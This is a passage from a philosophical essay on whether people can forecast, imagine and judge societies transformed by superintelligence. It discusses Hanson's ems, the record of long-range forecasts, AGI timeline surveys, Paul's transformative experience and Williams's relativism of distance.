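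This assumes that the creators give the system the values they intend and don't change their minds afterwards, although new technology has often changed people's minds. It also assumes that someone can tell now what would satisfy a given value. Perhaps they can if the value is simple. If the people in control wanted only as much pleasure as possible, we could predict that they would fill space with whatever produces the most pleasure from the resources available. If they wanted human beings to flourish, we would first have to know what flourishing requires, and finding that out might take concepts that nobody has yet. Bostrom's method is therefore most informative about futures whose rulers want something simple, which many people would regard as among the worst futures.

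### Hanson's society of copies

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to predict far more than this. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people will learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI another way. An "em", short for emulation, thinks and feels much as the original person did, but people can copy it as easily as a file. Hanson applies standard theories from physics, computer science, economics and the other social sciences to a society made up mostly of ems.

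Because copying is cheap, the supply of workers grows until wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. Employers prefer copies of the best workers, so most ems descend from a small number of people. Ems can think much faster than humans, which makes signals between distant places seem slow, so they crowd into a few cities with enormous cooling systems. Hanson even predicts their customs. His view of foragers and farmers is much like Morris's, and because ems would be poor and work nearly all the time, he expects them to drift back towards the values of farmers.

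This method lets readers see which premise each conclusion rests on, so an economist who thinks the argument about wages is wrong can say where. But the starting assumption already looks doubtful, because the most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies trained on data, not copies of scanned brains. Hanson also assumes that ems compete hard with little regulation. A government that strictly limited copying could keep wages up, which would change much of the rest of the scenario.

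Long chains of inference are unreliable even when each step is likely to be right. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. The theories behind these inferences also come from studying people who have one body, one childhood and no copies. Nobody knows how much of economics or psychology would still apply to beings that differed in all three respects.

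Some of Hanson's conclusions require fewer assumptions than he makes. His argument about wages requires only workers that are cheap to copy and do the job as well as people do, so it also applies to AI systems. His predictions about loyalty among copies of the same person are harder to apply to AI systems.

### How old forecasts turned out

The record of past forecasts may be of limited help in judging how much to trust reasoning like Hanson's. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined that record for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He gives seven reasons why it is hard to learn much from the record.

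Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, when it was actually about 6.1 billion. But forecasters seldom said how confident they were, which makes it hard to judge their records. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure, but a bad one for someone who claimed to be 90 percent sure. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts later, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

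Most studies also don't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, so a forecaster can score well by predicting only what is obvious. MacIntyre cites economic forecasts for the OECD, a group of rich countries, that did worse than assuming growth would continue at its average rate over the previous ten years.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run better studies, but mostly of forecasts about the near future. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months ahead. In an earlier project, he asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, the "long-term" forecasts he could score were mostly for three to five years. Their accuracy had fallen towards that of random guessing, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected from how people talk about it.

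The most useful single test concerns *The Year 2000*, a book of 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" to "What?" Fewer than half came out as good and timely. The panel's highest and lowest ratings went to these:

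| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Widespread use of computers in business | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were accurate, and asks how confident they had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, at even odds "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have thought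 each item on the main list more likely than that. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected.

Albright reports that the forecasts' accuracy varied widely across nine fields, and three of the four best-rated forecasts are about computers or communication. Perhaps it was easier to foresee that computers would keep improving than that human hibernation would never be developed. If so, that is mildly encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but it doesn't help with predicting inventions that follow no existing trend.

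Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, spent about eight weeks searching old nonfiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and scored the hundreds of predictions it found. Their predictions are a better test than a collection of famous successes, because the three were well known for their novels whether or not their predictions came true. People still disagree about whether the record of such futurists is fine or quite bad, partly because so much depends on which predictions a scorer counts and how generously.

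Nearly all of this evidence is about technology. Albright's panel scored the inventions Kahn and Wiener predicted, but not their other claims about society. Among Muehlhauser's examples, the closest to a forecast of customs is a 1987 prediction that 52.0 percent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. That prediction was made only three years ahead and was about employment, so a forecaster could have got the percentage exactly right without knowing whether Germans thought mothers should work.

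So the record contains almost no evidence about how well people forecast customs. There are reasons to expect customs to be harder to forecast than inventions, since they depend partly on which inventions arrive and partly on how people then respond to them. Forecasters also have no reliable laws of social change to work from. According to one well-known theory, revolutions happen when rising hopes meet a sudden setback, but the historian Walter Laqueur offered Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as counterexamples. MacIntyre says that social scientists tend to keep using such generalisations despite the counterexamples, without saying exactly when the generalisations apply. There is even less basis for predicting whether superintelligence will bring back deference or make friendship rarer.

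### The moving date

Forecasts about AI have the same bias towards technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for the research organisation RAND. AI models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence.

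Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when many people are using it, and when it starts to transform society. Most methods forecast the capability, and few deal directly with its use or social effects. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. These delays are hard to estimate from history. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after it began to adopt electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

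The review uses even the term "societal transformation" to mean measurable effects on areas such as productivity, labour markets and national security. These effects are important and influence customs, but a forecast of them does not include what people will come to find admirable or disgusting.

The dates themselves have moved a long way:

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
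| AI researchers, on machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers, on full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on AGI | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |

In 2023 the researchers' forecasts for when machines could do every task better than people and when they could do every job were 69 years apart. Deployment takes time, but a machine that can do every task better than a person can presumably do every job, so it seems unlikely that most respondents had a considered reason for so large a gap. Metaculus uses a definition that is easier to meet than many others, which probably makes its dates earlier.

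Older studies found that people tended to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. That tendency cannot explain why the expected wait on Metaculus shrank from about 50 years to about seven. But Sarma and colleagues warn that nobody has a track record on this question, since AGI can arrive only once. In one tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. The review recommends using the forecasts to structure scenarios for planners rather than as exact predictions.

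Some of the people closest to the technology expect it even sooner. In January 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report, Amodei predicted that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, are a reason to take early dates seriously. METR times human professionals on tasks, then estimates the length of task that AI agents can complete alone half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the later results suggested that the doubling was speeding up. At the older rate, agents could carry out week-long pieces of a project by the late 2020s, and at the faster rate as early as late 2026 or early 2027. These dates assume that the trend continues, so a breakthrough or a plateau would make them wrong.

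Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so the general shift towards earlier dates is partly to their credit. It also suggests that many of the old dates were too late, whereas Kahn and Wiener expected most of the inventions on their list too early. The new estimates are about what AI will be able to do and when. Someone could correctly predict the month when AI will overtake the best researchers and still not know whether people in 2035 will think it wrong to switch an AI off.

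## Can we imagine an unfamiliar life well enough to value it?

Even a perfect forecast of society after superintelligence could leave people in the position of the villager with the angel's tables, who knew the facts but not what life in Leeds was like. Most people who wonder whether a future would be good try to picture a life in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks such pictures tend to fail in one of two ways.

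### Apes and bananas

Some imagined futures are too much like the present. Carlsmith calls a utopia *concrete* if its inventor describes it in specific, human-sized terms, as most novelists do. Its inhabitants are people like us who, say, hold property in common or have freer sexual customs. A friend of Carlsmith's imagines sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. George Orwell complained that all efforts to describe permanent happiness had failed, but Carlsmith doesn't think that failing to describe a perfect society tells us much about how good a society could be. He worries more that people who imagine concrete utopias take their present lives, remove the problems and make superficial changes, and so badly underestimate how different the best futures might be.

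Carlsmith suggests that the future could be far better than anyone can picture. He illustrates this with a remark by Bostrom, who imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans. Under advantages, the apes write that humans could have a lot of bananas. They are right, but they leave out music, geometry and jokes because they have no idea that such things are possible. The apes would also overlook bad things, such as tax returns and lying awake worrying about death.

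Other people describe what Carlsmith calls a *sublime* utopia, which they stress nobody today could understand. This avoids the apes' mistake but leaves them little to describe. Carlsmith compares two ideas of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and you see your family again. In the other, you enjoy eternal union with God in a perfect love that no finite mind can grasp. The second avoids objections to details such as the hymns, but it gives most people much less to look forward to. We can't rank a future from a description this empty. Anyone told only that life in 2040 will be wonderful beyond comprehension has to take "wonderful" on trust, and someone promoting a terrible future could use the same words.

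### Further in the same direction

Carlsmith proposes starting from the best moments of life and extrapolating. His favourite example is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), in which a being from a wonderful future urges a present-day reader to look back at their moments of greatest joy and treat them as fading proof that a higher kind of life is possible. Carlsmith agrees that such moments prove life can be at least as good as the best experience anyone has had, and he adds that people tend to forget how good that was.

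Carlsmith also thinks minds could have far better experiences than any that people know. A human brain has some 100 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at hundreds of metres per second at most. None of these figures is close to a physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry already make a dramatic difference to how life feels, so a long and careful effort to redesign minds might find these better states. The physical part of this argument seems right, but as Carlsmith admits, it doesn't follow that people would value the new states. He suspects that if he is wrong, the limit will lie in human values rather than in the range of possible minds.

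The villager could try the same method. His best moments might be a harvest supper, a child's recovery from fever and an Easter mass at which he felt close to God. From these he would extrapolate to a country where nobody goes hungry, children survive and everyone feels close to God. He would learn what he would want from a better society but, apart from the food and the surviving children, very little about what people in Leeds value in theirs. A monk, a soldier and a new mother would start from different moments and might imagine different utopias.

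A good life is also more than a series of good moments. A wedding day can be wonderful partly because of the years before and after it, and making every day a wedding day would not improve a marriage. Carlsmith thinks his method also works for relationships and communities, where it may be more useful. For example, someone who has belonged to an unusually honest group of friends has some idea of what a more honest society would be like.

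Carlsmith expects that people who really understood utopia, however strange it turned out to be, would recognise in it what moved them in their own best moments. This is hard to test, because only people who had changed enough to understand utopia could report on it. If they did recognise what had moved them, the change might have given them new tastes, and if they didn't, Carlsmith could reply that they hadn't fully understood. The claim seems about half right for the apes. An ape that became human would find play, warmth and company again in its new life, but it might also come to love geometry, which doesn't seem to resemble any of its old pleasures.

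### Vampires and breakfast

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in some cases no amount of effort or cleverness would make up for a lack of experience. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent, and modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals. All your friends have already done it. They say they would never go back and that life has a meaning it never had before, but that they can't explain it to a mere human.

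Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate that followed, sets out the reasoning behind the puzzle. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person gives each possible outcome of an option a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The person then picks the option with the highest total, which is its expected value.
2. When the choice is about the person's own life, part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live it.
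3. The person has to work out that part by imagining the outcome.
4. Nobody can imagine a kind of experience that they have never had.
5. So if an outcome involves such an experience, its value is missing and the person cannot work out the total.

A low-stakes example is choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast. Durian is a Southeast Asian fruit. Some people call it the king of fruits, and others say eating it is like eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer. If you order durian, you know you will taste it, so the probability is clear. But Paul thinks that if you have never tried durian, you can't assign a value to its taste, and so can't say which fruit's taste you would prefer.

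Eating durian teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise, but it leaves you much the same person. Other experiences also change what you care about, and Paul reserves the term *transformative experience* for those that do both. Her real-life examples include having a first child and, for a deaf adult who has built a life in the Deaf community, getting an implant that makes hearing possible. People facing such choices also have to decide whether to go by their present values or the ones they will have afterwards, which is hard even for someone who knows both.

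### An IQ of 500

Superintelligence might make it possible to redesign human minds, and several philosophers have applied Paul's argument to that prospect. In *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) argue that a choice is rational only if the chooser considers enough substantial information, and that people cannot get enough information about a transformative experience before they have it. They conclude that, because some enhancements would be transformative experiences, it can sometimes be impossible in principle to make a rational choice to enhance oneself.

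They contrast losing a limb with having an IQ of 500. Losing a limb may be transformative too, but researchers have interviewed many people who have lost one, whereas nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. They compare people today to the human race before the first astronauts. Astronauts who see the Earth from space often describe a profound change in how they think about humanity and nature, and later astronauts seem to feel it just as strongly despite having heard about it from earlier ones. The change doesn't always do them good. After returning from the moon, Buzz Aldrin found no project worth devoting himself to and struggled with alcoholism for years.

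Lyreskog and McKeown acknowledge limits to their argument. They do not think that most enhancements would be transformative, or that governments should ban the ones that are, since having children is also transformative and people are free to do it. They also allow that someone could rationally choose an enhancement in order to explore new states of mind. They add that refusing enhancement may be harder to justify than it seems, because someone who knows only their present life and what they value in it may be in no position to prefer it to a life they don't know. If so, ignorance of the future is no argument for staying as we are.

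One of their own examples suggests that their first premise is weaker than it looks. A game show contestant who wants as much money as possible has to choose between two closed boxes, one orange and one purple. The choice is arbitrary until the host mentions that purple boxes always contain the bigger prize. The contestant can then choose rationally without seeing inside, because they already know what money is worth to them. Choosing an enhancement could be similar for a mother who wants it only to find a cure for her son's disease, but not for someone who wants it because enhanced life is supposed to be richer.

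Vukov (2021) argues in *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement* that it is never rational to choose massive cognitive enhancement for oneself, which would count against the mother's choice. If people choose it for what it will be like, Paul's argument applies. If they choose it for other reasons, they ignore something that should count at least in part. This second claim seems too strict. What it is like may be one consideration among several, and a mother who gives it little weight when her child is dying does not seem irrational.

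### A longer shopping list

There is a little evidence about what happens when people try to imagine having better minds. In *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, Tubig and Klein (2024) describe early results from interviews with people who have a close relative with dementia and may be at risk of it themselves. The participants watched short videos about imaginary brain implants, then discussed whether the devices would make their lives better. One implant improved short-term memory enough that its user could remember a long grocery list without writing it down, and might have a better memory than anyone they knew.

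Most interviewees could discuss the ethics of such implants in general, but some had trouble when asked what it would be like to have one. They asked for technical details, or compared the implants to pacemakers, hearing aids and gadgets in science-fiction films. One said it would be "cool" to get back the memory they had at 20, but said of anything better, "I have no idea what that would be like."

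Tubig and Klein suggest that participants may have struggled because enhancement is a transformative experience, but they also consider that the videos may have contained too little information. They do not report how many people they interviewed or how many had trouble, and some of the quotations come from an earlier study about devices for treating illness. The modesty of the device also counts against their suggestion, since remembering a grocery list is a much smaller change than becoming a vampire. If people call even the smaller change "hard to imagine", their saying so is poor evidence that an experience cannot be imagined.

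People still reached a verdict. In a similar survey, *In the spectrum of people who are healthy* (2024), 56 percent of 25 people who thought they had a higher risk of dementia called such an implant morally acceptable, compared with about 25 percent of 4,726 people in a national American sample. Perhaps the people in the smaller group knew what memory loss is like and judged from that.

Real people with extraordinary memories can also help us imagine an unfamiliar life. One woman, known as AJ, remembered almost every day of her life and described her memory as a film that never stops. She could be talking to someone while part of her mind was on the Friday in December 1982 when she started a job in a shop. She found this a burden, though someone who knew only the annoyance of forgetting things would probably have expected her to be delighted.

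### Who will be choosing in ten years?

People may also fail to foresee how much they themselves will change. The best-known evidence is from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), a paper based on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the three main studies, participants described themselves as they were now. Some also described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and others as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, matching 30-year-olds predicting their thirties with 40-year-olds remembering theirs.

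| What might change | Participants | Effect of predicting instead of remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits | 7,519 | −0.14 |
| Importance of ten basic values | 2,717 | −0.46 |
| Best friend and favourite music, food, holiday and hobby | 7,130 | −0.19 |

The effects are standardised regression coefficients, and a negative number means people predicted less change than older people remembered. The gap was largest for values. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago in the coming week.

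Quoidbach and colleagues offer two explanations. People may like themselves as they are and not want to think about changing. Or they may find it hard to imagine how they will change and conclude that they probably won't. If the second is right, people make a mistake like the apes' in everyday life, expecting to go on caring about the same things because they can't think of anything new they will care about.

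Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, explains problems with the method. Nobody followed the participants for ten years to see how much they changed, so the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. And predicting no change can be sensible for someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction. Suppose a man scores 4 out of 7 for sociability and thinks he is equally likely to end up at 2 or at 6. His best single guess is 4, so the researchers would count him as predicting no change, though he is sure he will move two points. The concert prices are also hard to interpret, because people know what their old favourites went on to record.

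Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They compared their results with an American survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 means no change. In their own study, present personality agreed with remembered personality almost equally, at 0.51, and with predicted personality at 0.65. But the two studies used different personality tests. The researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, which removes the problem of direction, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. They did not run either check for values.

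Later studies did follow the same people over time, though most measured only life satisfaction. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) used ratings from 0 to 10 that 2,390 American adults gave in three rounds, about nine years apart. About 36 percent had expected too little change, 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had expected too much. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the same survey and found that people underestimated change on average. They argued that average satisfaction across a group can stay almost the same while each person's satisfaction changes.

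The two sides agree about the numbers. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) found that people predicted their life satisfaction would shift by 0.82 points on average, up or down, and that it actually shifted by 0.97. But people also expected more improvement than they got. The 0.15-point gap between the predicted and actual shifts is small, and some of it may be noise. People's answers vary from day to day even when their lives haven't changed, which adds to the measured change between two surveys but hardly affects a prediction made in the same sitting as the present rating.

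Newer evidence about personality doesn't depend on memory. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought personality changed less than nearly everything else on the list. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The Americans were rating people in general, though, and may think differently about themselves.

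So people probably do underestimate how much their personalities will change. For values, which matter more here, the evidence still comes mainly from comparing memories with predictions. All of the evidence also comes from ordinary decades. If ten years brought a century's worth of new technology and ideas, people would presumably be worse at predicting what they would care about at the end.

### Deciding without having been there

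One of several ways to answer Paul is to treat the missing value as ordinary uncertainty and use *testimony*, the reports of people who have had the experience. Suppose half of those who try durian love it and half hate it, and you would score loving it at 12 and hating it at −10. Its expected value to you is then 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−10) = 1, so if pineapple scores 5, pineapple is the better choice. Several of the philosophers Villiger surveys have built models of this kind.

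Paul accepts that testimony provides some information, but thinks a choice based on it alone would hardly be your own. Vampires also judge their lives by vampire preferences. If the bite makes everyone love being a vampire, their enthusiasm doesn't show that you, as you are now, have a reason to be bitten. For a society that does not yet exist, even this kind of testimony is unavailable.

*Analogy* is more promising. Some critics think Paul underestimates imagination, because most new experiences resemble familiar ones in some respects. A woman who has helped to bring up her sister's children knows more about parenthood than someone who has never looked after a child. Villiger also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But people may predict both poorly.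 Researchers can also study only transformative outcomes that people have already lived through, which excludes having an IQ of 500.

Paul's own answer is to choose for the sake of discovery. You can know whether you want to find out what being a vampire is like, even if you can't know whether you would enjoy it. Few philosophers have accepted this answer. If the unknown feel of vampire life could outweigh any other consideration, it could presumably outweigh the value of finding out too. Wanting to find out also doesn't help anyone who must choose between two unfamiliar lives, since both would be discoveries.

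People can also judge a life by features other than how it feels. According to Villiger, Antti Kauppinen thinks that big decisions should rest on what is objectively worthwhile, builds on a person's past efforts and fits their commitments. Paul replies that the unknown feel of a life might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. Suppose the known features of a new life are worth 10 points more than those of your present one, and how it feels could add or subtract up to 100 points. If you think each possible gain is as likely as a loss of the same size, these cancel out on average and the new life is still 10 points better. But someone who knows nothing about how the new life would feel has no obvious reason to think that.

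How much the feel of a life should count may depend on a person's outlook. Paul says that anyone in an affluent Western culture who ignored it would be rejecting a central part of how that culture thinks about such choices. The villager does not belong to such a culture. If he believed that God wanted him to move to Leeds, he might go without wondering whether he would like it.

### Choosing for other people

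Paul writes about people deciding for themselves. A government that allowed or banned superintelligence would be deciding mostly for others, including many who are not yet born. People born into the new society would never go through the transformation, and would find it as normal to live there as people today find it to have electric light. So the government's question is mainly what life would be like for people who had known nothing else, rather than what the change would be like.

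In one respect, testimony is more useful to a government than to an individual, because a government needs to know how a population would fare and can manage without knowing how each person would. If 70 percent of people love durian, you still don't know whether you will, but a canteen manager knows roughly how many portions to order. But the government would need testimony from people who had already tried the new way of life, and the first to try it would be volunteers, who are probably keener than average. Their praise would also be weak evidence if the technology could make people content with anything.

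We can still imagine parts of the new society by analogy. Pensioners and heirs know something about life without paid work, and children know what it is like to depend on minds that understand far more than they do. Some heirs are bored and some children are frightened, so not all of these analogies make the future look good. It is harder to imagine the parts together. A pensioner, for example, lives among people who still work, and usually remembers working.

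The wish to discover what a new kind of life is like is a much weaker reason when you are choosing for other people. You may risk your own happiness to find out what it is like to be a vampire, but your curiosity gives you no right to have your neighbours turned into vampires. Vukov similarly argues that choosing massive enhancement for others, such as one's children, can be rational or moral but not both.

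The strongest reply is that we can judge an unfamiliar life by features other than how it feels. Someone who can't imagine living in a society can still know that it starves nobody, tortures nobody and lets its members leave. Paul finds such impersonal reasoning unsatisfying because it leaves out what your future would be like for you, but nobody wants an official's choice of water supply to depend on what the official would enjoy.

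Lyreskog and McKeown object that if people have no personal grounds for choosing an enhancement, the claim that society needs it is doubtful. This objection is strong if the claimed benefit is that enhanced people would have richer lives. It is weaker if the claimed benefit is that they would start fewer wars, since anyone can see why that would be good.

The worry about swamping also remains, and it could be worse in a society with trillions of AI beings. A table of wars, diseases and incomes could look excellent while most of the inhabitants suffered in ways it didn't record, or felt nothing at all. An official who judged by the table alone would be comparing societies only on what people today know how to measure.

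### Imagining that wrong is right

People can fail to imagine a life because they disapprove of it, as well as because they lack experience of it. *Imaginative resistance* is difficulty or unwillingness in imagining that something one finds morally wrong is right. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that readers easily accept an old poet's mistaken beliefs about the world but struggle to accept his morals. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the example of a story in which a woman kills her baby and the narrator adds that she did the right thing, because it was a girl. Readers who would accept dragons on the narrator's word won't accept this, and conclude instead that the narrator is monstrous or that the characters have terrible beliefs.

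Philosophers disagree about whether readers *can't* or *won't* imagine that a morally repugnant claim in a story is true. Tamar Gendler argues that they mostly won't, because they suspect that the author wants them to adopt the same moral view in real life. The difference matters for imagining the future because deciding to try can overcome unwillingness but not inability.

Suppose that by 2040 people routinely copy themselves before dangerous trips, and nobody mourns a traveller who dies, because the copy carries on with the traveller's life. Most people today can imagine a society that believes this is fine, but they find it much harder to imagine that it *is* fine, and that a widow who lives with the copy has lost nothing. So they are likely to picture her as numb or deluded. Someone who pictures her that way will rank the society low, but only because they have built their own verdict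 into the picture. They may be right about her, but the picture isn't independent evidence that they are.

In reply to this sort of worry, Danaher argues that historians and anthropologists learn to understand outlooks they do not share. A historian of Japan can come to see why a disgraced samurai thought it honourable to kill himself, and what he thought he would lose by living, without wanting anyone to do it now. This shows that people can overcome imaginative resistance, at least partly. But it takes years, and the historian has letters, poems and court records to learn from. Anyone imagining 2040 has no such records, only fiction by people who live now.

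Practice on real societies should still help, because someone who has learned to make sense of the samurai will be slower to assume that the widow must be numb. But they can't check whether they have understood her, whereas an anthropologist who misreads a funeral can ask the family what it meant, and the family will often correct the mistake.

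## Can one society judge another whose outlook it does not share?

Suppose someone understood the widow who lives contentedly with her husband's copy as well as a good historian understands the samurai. They could explain what she believes and why she does not mourn, but they might still doubt that they had any right to call her society worse than their own. *Relativism of Distance* (2018) discusses psychological research which suggests that many ordinary people are relativists about societies far away in space or time. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that they are partly right.

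### Samurai, chiefs and phlogiston

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams rejects the simpler kinds of relativism. Some relativists conclude that it is wrong to judge any other society, but they mean this "wrong" to hold for everyone, which contradicts their own theory. People also keep their moral reactions when they meet another culture. Those who do not practise human sacrifice will probably be horrified when they meet people who do. Their horror makes sense even if they have no idea what the ritual means to those who perform it, because they can see that somebody is deliberately killing a captive.

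Williams asks instead whether anything depends on the difference between two outlooks. A *real confrontation* between them occurs when both are real options for some group of people. An outlook is a real option for a group if they already hold it or could go over to it. To go over to it, they must be able to live inside it in their actual circumstances, keep their hold on reality and avoid deceiving themselves on a large scale. In a *notional confrontation*, people know about both outlooks, but at least one is not a real option. Williams first drew this distinction in "The Truth in Relativism" (1974–75). According to Porto Macedo's *Is Bernard Williams' Distance Relativism Really Defeated by Heidi Hurd's Attack* (2020), he also required there that people be able to justify going over.

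The life of a medieval samurai or a Bronze Age chief is not a real option for anyone now. Someone today can buy a sword and learn the samurai code, but he has no lord to serve and no neighbours who would think less of him for breaking it. Sometimes only one of two societies can adopt the other's way of life. Members of surviving traditional societies can take up some version of modern life, but modern people cannot take up theirs. If the villager moved to Leeds for good, he might eventually become a citizen of Leeds, but nobody in Leeds could become a villager who had never wondered whether God really ranks lords above labourers. Williams says there is no route back from reflection, because someone would have to stop people asking questions that have already occurred to them.

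The *relativism of distance* is the view that words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" apply to another outlook only in a real confrontation. In a notional one, people make no judgement at all, not even that the samurai's values were right for the samurai. In a real confrontation, a judgement helps people decide whether to join the others, resist them or copy some of what they do. Nobody now has to make such a decision about the samurai, so Williams thinks that judging them loses its point. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, imagines the philosopher Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices, and asks how this affects anybody's ethical thought.

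The argument also depends on Williams's view that ethics is not objective in the way that science is. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. No chemist could sincerely go back to that theory, so the confrontation with it is notional, but people can still call it false because it conflicts with much that they know. Williams doubts that anyone has comparable grounds for calling a whole ethical outlook false.

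He applies the view to large bodies of belief and attitude rather than single practices, and says it may not cover justice. Past societies had their own ideas of justice, modern ideas of justice descend from them, and one can call a society unjust without deciding whom to blame. By 1985 he no longer held without qualification that the relativist standpoint is correct for ethical outlooks.

### Responsibility without a real option

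Williams discusses the future in the last two pages of his chapter on relativism. He calls it the only case in which people face values purely notionally and yet bear some responsibility for them. He concludes that people should pass on to later generations their knowledge, the habit of free inquiry, and the resources for an adequate life, but should not try to "seal determinate values into future society". He accepts that parents will try to pass on more than this to their children, which has little effect on remote generations. He thinks that if new developments gave people more influence over remote generations, they would do better not to use it. He admits that even free inquiry is not neutral, since it suits some ways of life and rules out others.

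He was not writing about superintelligence, so applying his view to it means extending it. If a government trained a superintelligence on the values of 2026 and put it in charge of schools, courts and armies, it would be using the kind of influence he warned against. But his advice is hard to follow if a century of change takes ten years. A girl born in 2026 might then grow up among ideas that would otherwise have arisen in her great-grandchildren's time. Her parents would have reason to pass on their values because she is their child, but also to hold back because she would live in what they would consider the remote future.

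Whether a society after superintelligence counts as a real option depends on how far ahead it is. Nobody can live in one now, but Williams says that an outlook may become possible for people if their situation changes, and that one must ask whether it could. The samurai's circumstances have gone for good, whereas the new society might arrive while most people alive today are still here to adapt to it. Many probably would, as people from traditional societies adapt to cities. The confrontation would then be real, and Williams's relativism would not rule out judging that society now. A world of copied and merged minds several compressed centuries later might be beyond the reach of anyone still recognisably human, in which case confrontation with it would be notional.

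Even there, Williams's reason for not judging the past does not apply to futures shaped by superintelligence. He broadly agrees with the philosopher R. G. Collingwood that people should call the past neither better nor worse than the present, because nobody is asking them to choose it. But people who decide whether to allow superintelligence are choosing, at least in part, what comes after it. They should therefore judge that future if they follow Williams's reason, even though the definition of notional confrontation implies that they should suspend judgement. The reason seems the better guide, because it is odd to say that people may bring a society about but may not ask whether it would be a good one.

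Williams's response to this responsibility was restraint. It is unclear what restraint would mean for voters deciding whether to allow superintelligence. Allowing it might lock in the values of later generations, and banning it permanently would deny them some of the outlooks they might have had.

Williams's view is also difficult to apply to the future because, he says, taking the suspension of judgement seriously requires thinking of the other society realistically and as a whole. Many stories about exotic peoples are fantasies that serve the teller's own moral purposes, and he remarks in a note that such fantasies have moved on to extraterrestrials, who cannot contradict them. Imagined societies of the far future cannot contradict them either. Someone who refuses to judge "the world of 2100" out of respect for its outlook has not yet said what that outlook is.

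### Ankles and the cane

The philosopher Miranda Fricker thinks Williams's test gives the wrong answers even for societies that exist or have existed. *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker 2010) starts from his claim that all confrontations between cultures today are real. A group of Western liberals could not take on the outlook of a Yemeni village and live by it at home, so by his own test that confrontation is notional. The test also seems to make our confrontation with the Victorians notional, because a group of Londoners today could not sincerely come to believe that women lack the standing to vote, or feel ashamed to show their ankles. Yet Williams never meant to put the Victorians beyond judgement.

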